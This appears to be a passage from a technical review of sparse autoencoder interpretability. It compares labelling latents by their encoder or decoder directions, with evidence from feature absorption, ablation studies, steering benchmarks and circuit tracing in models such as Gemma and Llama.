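The loosest option is to have no decoder, so that there is nothing for the encoder to disagree with. Oursland (2026), in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, trains a single linear layer with a ReLU and treats each output as a distance, so that 0 means a strong match. The main term of the loss is

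−log Σ exp(−distanceⱼ)

which is low when at least one unit matches the input closely. Reconstruction normally keeps units from dying or duplicating each other. Without it, Oursland adds one penalty on units whose output barely varies and another on units whose outputs are correlated. With the main term alone, all 64 units died.

Oursland compared this model with a standard SAE on images of handwritten digits, using 64 units for each. A linear classifier trained on the decoder-free model's outputs identified the digit with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for one trained on the SAE's outputs. The decoder-free model had 27% of its units active on a typical image, compared with 50% for the SAE, and its weights looked like digits. When Oursland used its transposed encoder as a substitute decoder, its reconstruction error was 0.143, more than five times the SAE's 0.026.

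These results provide little evidence about superposition, because the images have 784 dimensions and the model has only 64 units. Oursland did not tune the standard SAE or test the method on language-model activations. The method also lacks the decoder direction that researchers use for steering, and the encoder direction is a doubtful replacement because a unit's output rises as the input moves away from what the unit represents.

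## Should a latent be read through what activates it or through what it writes?

The evidence favors labeling a latent using both the texts that activate it and its decoder direction. The texts are the better guide to when the latent fires, and the decoder direction is the better guide to what happens when a researcher amplifies or removes it. Neither reading reliably predicts the other, partly because training does not make the encoder and decoder directions agree, and partly because the language model's later layers transform what the latent writes.

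### Three positions

The argument for reading the decoder direction is that it approximates the feature's direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call the encoder discriminative and the decoder generative. Citing the neuroimaging work of Haufe and colleagues on filters and patterns, they conclude that encoder directions are unlikely to be clean representations of features. An encoder direction that cancels a neighbouring feature contains a negative amount of that neighbour, which helps detection but makes the direction misleading as a description of the latent's own feature.

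The argument for reading a latent through the inputs that activate it is that a label usually describes when the latent fires, and only inputs can test that description. Firing depends on the latent's bias, its threshold and, in a TopK SAE, the scores of the other latents, none of which are in the decoder direction. Reading the top texts also avoids the neuroimaging objection, because it doesn't require interpreting the encoder's coordinates. An encoder component along which activations barely vary would distort a reading of the encoder vector but would hardly change the ranking of the texts.

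Liu and Deng argue for treating a latent as a pair, what activates it and what it writes, because either can be interpretable without the other. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a unit that fires mainly on texts about business and finance, and amplifying it promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions point to expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. But two descriptions are harder to use than one label, and they may have no evident connection.

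Part of the disagreement is about what a label is for. Someone who wants to name the language model's features has a reason to prefer the decoder, but someone using a latent as a detector needs to know when it fires, whether or not it matches a feature exactly.

### The absorbed pair as a test

Feature absorption is difficult to interpret using only what activates a latent or only what it writes. In the earlier example, the general latent (for tokens starting with S) has encoder direction p − c and decoder direction p. The specific latent (for the word "short") has encoder direction √2c and decoder direction (p + c)/√2.

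| Latent | Label from the encoder | Label from the decoder | Which label names one feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Starts with S, except "short" | Starts with S | Decoder |
| Specific | "short" | "short" mixed with "starts with S" | Encoder |

Always using the same direction therefore mislabels one of the two latents. The weights do not show when to switch directions, because features that really do overlap can lead to the same SAE, and in that case the decoder label is correct for both latents. Choosing between the labels requires evidence from outside the SAE, such as a probe.

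The encoder's label for the general latent draws an odd boundary, but it accurately describes when the latent fires. Reading activating inputs in the usual way would not produce it, because an annotator sees only texts on which the latent fired. Those texts all contain words starting with S, so the annotator writes "starts with S". This label names the right feature but wrongly implies that the latent detects every case. Testing the label on further texts would reveal the error only if they included "short".

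With realistic strengths, the specific latent's decoder label can also look correct while leaving out part of what ablating the latent removes. Latent 1085 in Gemma 2 2B absorbed "starts with S" on "short". Its decoder direction is so far from the first-letter probe that its closest tokens would probably be about "short", but it fires strongly enough to write the general "starts with S" feature as well.

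### Reading both directions from the weights

Liu and Deng read both sides of a latent from the weights alone. For the input side, they take the inner product of the encoder direction with the embedding of every token, which is the vector that first represents the token inside the model. The highest-scoring tokens should be the ones that activate the latent. For the output side, they pass the decoder direction through the model's final normalization and its unembedding, the matrix that converts the last activation into a score for each possible next token. Researchers call this projection the logit lens. The highest-scoring tokens should be the ones that the latent makes more likely.

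A latent counts as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. Liu and Deng set the cutoff for each measure at the median of one calibration layer and applied it to every layer. As a check, they showed Llama-3-70B-Instruct the top five tokens of 1,000 passing and 1,000 failing latents per layer and asked whether each latent's tokens shared one meaning. Its answers agreed well with the classification, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

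The table gives the average share of latents that pass, at the median cutoffs and at stricter ones set at the 75th percentile.

| Model | Decoder, median cutoffs | Encoder, median cutoffs | Decoder, strict cutoffs | Encoder, strict cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.0% | 24.7% | 9.9% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.6% | 25.2% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 8.9% | 6.9% | 3.2% |

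In both Gemma models, the two projections gave similar profiles. The share was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder's share was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network, while the decoder's share rose from near zero to more than 50% in the final layer. Liu and Deng conclude that early latents in Llama specialize in recognizing input tokens and late ones in predicting output tokens.

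They attribute the difference between the models to tied embeddings. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed and predict tokens, while Llama uses two. But the Gemma SAEs also have much higher encoder-decoder cosines than the Llama SAEs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tied embeddings. The match in Gemma is also only between the shares of latents that pass under each projection. Both projections could pass a quarter of the latents without passing the same ones, and at the strict cutoffs the shares themselves differ by a factor of two or more.

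Part of the pattern across depth may come from the method, because token embeddings describe activations best near the input and the unembedding describes them best near the output. A latent in the middle of Llama might detect sarcasm by reading a direction that earlier layers computed, which need not resemble any token's embedding. Such a latent would fail both tests even if its activating texts had an obvious theme.

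### What the ablations test

To check the output side, Liu and Deng took 100 semantic latents from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. For each latent, they took the prompt on which it fires most strongly and cut the prompt off at the token where the latent peaks. They then set the latent's activation to zero and measured how much the next-token score of its top token changed. The control was a latent from the same layer that failed all three criteria, fired on the same token and had a decoder direction within 5% of the length of the original latent's.

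Removing the semantic latent changed the score more than removing the control did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for controls. In Gemma, the effect was largest in layer 40, the last layer tested.

This comparison favors the semantic latents in two ways. The measured token is the semantic latent's own top token, and there is no particular reason to expect the control to affect it. The controls also match the semantic latents in the length of the decoder direction but not in activation. Each semantic latent is at its peak, so the control may be contributing much less. The overall change in the next-token distribution, which does not depend on the chosen token, was also far larger for the semantic latents. The projection therefore identifies latents with real effects on the output, but the size of the advantage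 is uncertain.

The ablation sets a latent's activation to zero, which tests the effect of what the latent writes but not whether the tokens on the encoder's list activate it. Liu and Deng acknowledge this and cite the agreement with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as support for the encoder side. But that model judged only whether the tokens belong together, and a coherent list can still be wrong about what activates the latent. A direct test would put the listed tokens into new texts and record whether the latent activates.

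Some latents write information that attention heads use, rather than directly promoting output tokens. An attention head compares a query from one token with keys from others to decide where to take information from. Liu and Deng projected decoder directions onto the queries and keys of the next layer. For 54% of latents in Gemma-2-9B, at least one head would put more than 95% of its attention on just ten other latents when the latent was used as a query. In Llama-3.1-8B the figure was 10%. Removing such a latent changed the head's attention pattern more than removing a matched control in 93% to 100% of pairs. A list of output tokens would not show this function, so a latent with an incoherent list may still write something useful.

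### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared written descriptions of latents rather than lists of tokens. They tested the standard descriptions, which are based on top-activating texts, and two output-centric methods that give a language model tokens associated with the latent. One method uses the tokens that the logit lens ranks highest and lowest for the latent, and the other uses the tokens whose scores change most when the latent is amplified.

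They tested each description in two ways:

- For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation.
- For the output test, a language model saw three sets of generated texts, one from amplifying the latent and two from amplifying random others. It had to pick the set that fit the description, so chance is 33%.

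The sample covered 9,600 SAE latents in Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. Descriptions from activating inputs generally did better on the input test, and output-centric descriptions did better on the output test, with gaps as large as 15 to 30 percentage points. For latents on Gemma's residual stream, the judge picked the right texts for 49% of descriptions from activating inputs and 57% of those from the logit lens. Combining the sources did best, and for Gemma the combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

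Combining the sources also improved the input test, so what a latent writes carries information about what activates it. An experiment on dead latents supports this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents in Gemma-2 2B SAEs that had never fired in the reference data and wrote 1,600 prompts for each, based on the output-centric descriptions and tokens. Of the residual-stream latents, 62% fired on at least one of their prompts, compared with only 9% of the MLP latents. One success in 1,600 attempts is an easy standard to meet, and in most successful cases the prompt was a single token after the beginning-of-text marker, which is an unusual context.

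The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 latents. They were similar for 41%. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. This sample included only descriptions that passed both tests, so it may not represent latents in general.

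Descriptions of what activates a latent and what it writes can differ even when its encoder and decoder directions are identical, as with the tied latent that fired on apostrophes and promoted a following "s". The differences therefore do not measure the angle between the two directions. Nobody has yet separated how much of the disagreement comes from the vectors and how much from the later layers. Repeating the comparison on tied and untied SAEs trained on the same activations would be one way to do this.

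Output-centric descriptions also have limitations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that their methods may struggle with latents that are hard to describe in words, such as ones that track a token's position. The effect of amplifying a latent can also depend on the steering strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* examined a latent in Qwen3-1.7B whose top-activating texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a coefficient of +500, it answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At +1,000, the disclaimers disappeared. A test at a single strength could therefore have confirmed or rejected the label, depending on the strength. A later screen of 50 latents in the same model found no other coherent switch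 of this kind, but steering strong enough to change the style had already degraded the text.

### Detecting a concept and steering toward it

Common steering recipes use the encoder to select latents and the decoder to build the steering vector. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes one that compares latent activations on texts with and without the desired behavior, keeps the latents that differ most, and combines their decoder directions. The recipe works only if latents that respond to a concept also push the model toward it.

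Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench* on 500 concepts from existing labels of Gemma Scope latents, using two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they used the latent's encoder to detect the concept in new texts and the latent's decoder direction to steer. The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is high only if the answer contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

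| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing latents by how well they detected the concept on labelled examples, instead of by their labels, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. So a latent that responds to a concept does not necessarily write it. The score of 0.695 also shows that labels from activating texts can be poor descriptions even of inputs. Wu and colleagues attribute the low score partly to the labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss broader concepts.

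The linear probe and the difference in means detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means steered more than twice as well. This fits the distinction between filters and patterns, and the results of Sadeghi and Becker. But the direction trained for both tasks detected as well as the probe and steered better than either. One vector can therefore both detect and steer well for a single known concept, though an SAE's vectors also have to distinguish thousands of latents from one another.

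Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the poor steering results come largely from choosing the wrong latents. They gave each latent two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience," raises the probability of whichever listed token ends up ranked highest.

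One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. The "primary" latent fails at steering even though its activating tokens and logit-lens tokens agree, so agreement between the two readings doesn't guarantee that a latent will steer well.

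Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents per layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and found that few had both high input scores and high output scores. Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third showed the reverse. Liu and Deng found that removing latents in layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B changed the logit of each latent's top token by a median of 1.4, which seems to conflict with the low output scores in early layers. But a change of that size alters the token's odds by a factor of only about four, so an unlikely token stays unlikely. Liu and Deng also used the prompt on which each latent fires most, whereas Arad and colleagues used a neutral one.

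On AxBench, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score in Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (21%). Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their results with the lower scores of Wu and colleagues (0.191 and 0.140), which their own unfiltered run did not reproduce. Filtering also removes the concepts whose latents fail the cutoff, while the competing methods are scored on every concept. The output score helps to pick latents for steering, but these results do not show that SAEs match supervised methods on the same concepts.

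*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* found a weak positive rank correlation (about 0.3) between how interpretable latents are and how well they steer. It proposes selecting latents by how much amplifying them changes the next-token distribution, which improved steering on three models by 52.5% compared with selecting them by Arad and colleagues' output score. Among latents selected by the proposed method, the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero.

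The strongest evidence against a sharp split comes from Jørgensen and Hansen. They labelled latents with the tags users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", based on how well each latent's firing predicted each tag. In two layers of Gemma-2-9B, the best latents for several of the site's forums steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected latents by output score, but removing that filter made only a modest difference. So the inputs that activate a latent can predict what it writes when the labels come from good data.

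This may work best for topics, since text about baseball usually continues to be about baseball. A latent that fires on "primary" and promotes "school" lacks this overlap between input and output. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag, so their result does not describe a typical latent. They tuned the selection by hand on one layer and seven forums, but not on the other layer.

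None of these studies swapped the two vectors by steering with encoder directions and detecting with decoder directions. The geometry suggests that steering with the encoder direction would be inefficient. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.5, a step of length 1 along the encoder direction moves the activation only 0.5 along the decoder direction and 0.87 perpendicular to it. Detecting with the decoder direction would bring back the cross-talk that an untied encoder cancels. AxBench has the data to run both tests, and the results would show how much the choice of vector matters separately from the choice of latent.

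### Ranking inputs by both directions

One proposed way to find absorption is to rank inputs separately by their encoder score and by their projection on the decoder direction, and to treat disagreement between the rankings as a warning. In the absorbed pair, the input p + c scores 0 on the general latent's encoder direction and 1 on its decoder direction. The latent is off, but the decoder ranking places this input level with inputs that activate it.

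Comparing rankings can reveal a hole even when the two directions are almost parallel and their cosine would not show it, as in the "short" example. With the strengths estimated there, the general latent's encoder direction is p − 0.12c. The input with both features, p + 8.3c, scores about 0 on the encoder direction and 1 on the decoder direction.

The main source of false alarms is ordinary interference. As the two-feature example showed, an input containing only a strong neighbouring feature can project further onto a latent's decoder direction than the latent's own feature does. The encoder then correctly scores the latent at 0. Full sparse inference would not help distinguish this case from absorption, because it leaves the latent off in both.

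Interference affects weak scores most. With the earlier estimate of 40 active features and random overlaps in 768 dimensions, more than 1% of tokens would project above 0.5 onto a given decoder direction by chance. If the feature occurs on one token in a thousand, false cases above 0.5 would outnumber true ones by more than ten to one. Almost no token would project above 1 by chance, so only the top of the decoder ranking is worth reading. Even there, strong features that overlap heavily with the direction can produce false cases.

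Reading the flagged texts can often resolve the ambiguity. If the texts that only the decoder ranks highly share the latent's property, as "short" shares "starts with S", the latent is failing to fire where it should. If they share a different property, the latent is right not to fire. In the first case, a researcher can look for the absorbing latent among those active on the flagged text. In the worked example, the specific latent fires at 1.41 and its decoder direction has an overlap of 0.71 with the general one, so it supplies the missing 1. Removing that latent's contribution would show whether the model uses it.

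Several problems would go unnoticed:

- The top of both rankings is the same for the absorbing latent itself, so the warning appears only on the general one.
- In hedging, both directions contain the same mixture of features, so both rankings are wrong in the same way.
- A tied TopK SAE can absorb features through competition alone, and with identical vectors there is no disagreement to find.

None of the studies here reports testing the method. The absorption metric of Chanin and colleagues comes closest, but it finds missed tokens with a trained probe instead of the decoder direction. Their first-letter task would suit a first test because the probes provide a reference for which tokens a latent misses. The test would measure how many of those tokens the decoder ranking flags and how many of the flagged tokens are false alarms. Until someone runs this test, disagreement between the rankings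 is a reason to look more closely at a latent but not evidence of absorption.

### Matching the direction to the purpose

The decoder direction is the better basis for comparing dictionaries, because the reconstruction loss determines it in every dimension, while the encoder direction partly reflects initialization. Comparing verbal descriptions is riskier. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) adds a latent's decoder direction to a model's activations and turns the result into a verbal explanation. It described two latents as "lessons learned" and "lessons", although their decoder directions had a cosine of only 0.09. Matching decoder directions can also mislead. The two latents in Pythia-160M, for example, write nearly the same thing but fire after different kinds of words.

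Tracing circuits means following how latents in one layer influence latents in a later one. This requires the decoder direction d_a of the earlier latent a and the encoder direction w_b of the later latent b. Each unit of a's activation changes b's score by w_b·d_a, ignoring whatever the layers in between add. Suppose d_a is (0.6, 0.8), w_b is (1, −0.75), and b's decoder direction is (1, 0). The true connection is 0, but comparing the two decoder directions would suggest a connection of 0.6.

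*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) applies this pairing to transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a later activation from an earlier one. It interprets what a transcoder latent reads using the decoder directions of an SAE on the source side, and what it writes using the encoder directions of another SAE on the target side. It also separates the connections the weights allow from those a given input uses, since a large inner product has no effect when the earlier latent is off.

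| Purpose | Direction that matters | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Finding inputs that contain a feature | Encoder, with its bias and threshold | Misses cases that a more specific latent has absorbed |
| Steering | Decoder | The effect may not match a label taken from activating texts, and it can change with strength |
| Ablation | Encoder for the amount, decoder for the direction | Leaves parts of the feature that other latents write, or removes an absorbed feature as well |
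| Comparing dictionaries | Decoder | Treats latents that write alike but fire on different inputs as the same |
| Tracing circuits | Decoder of the earlier latent, encoder of the later one | Includes connections that the input does not use, and omits a general latent where a specific one has replaced it |
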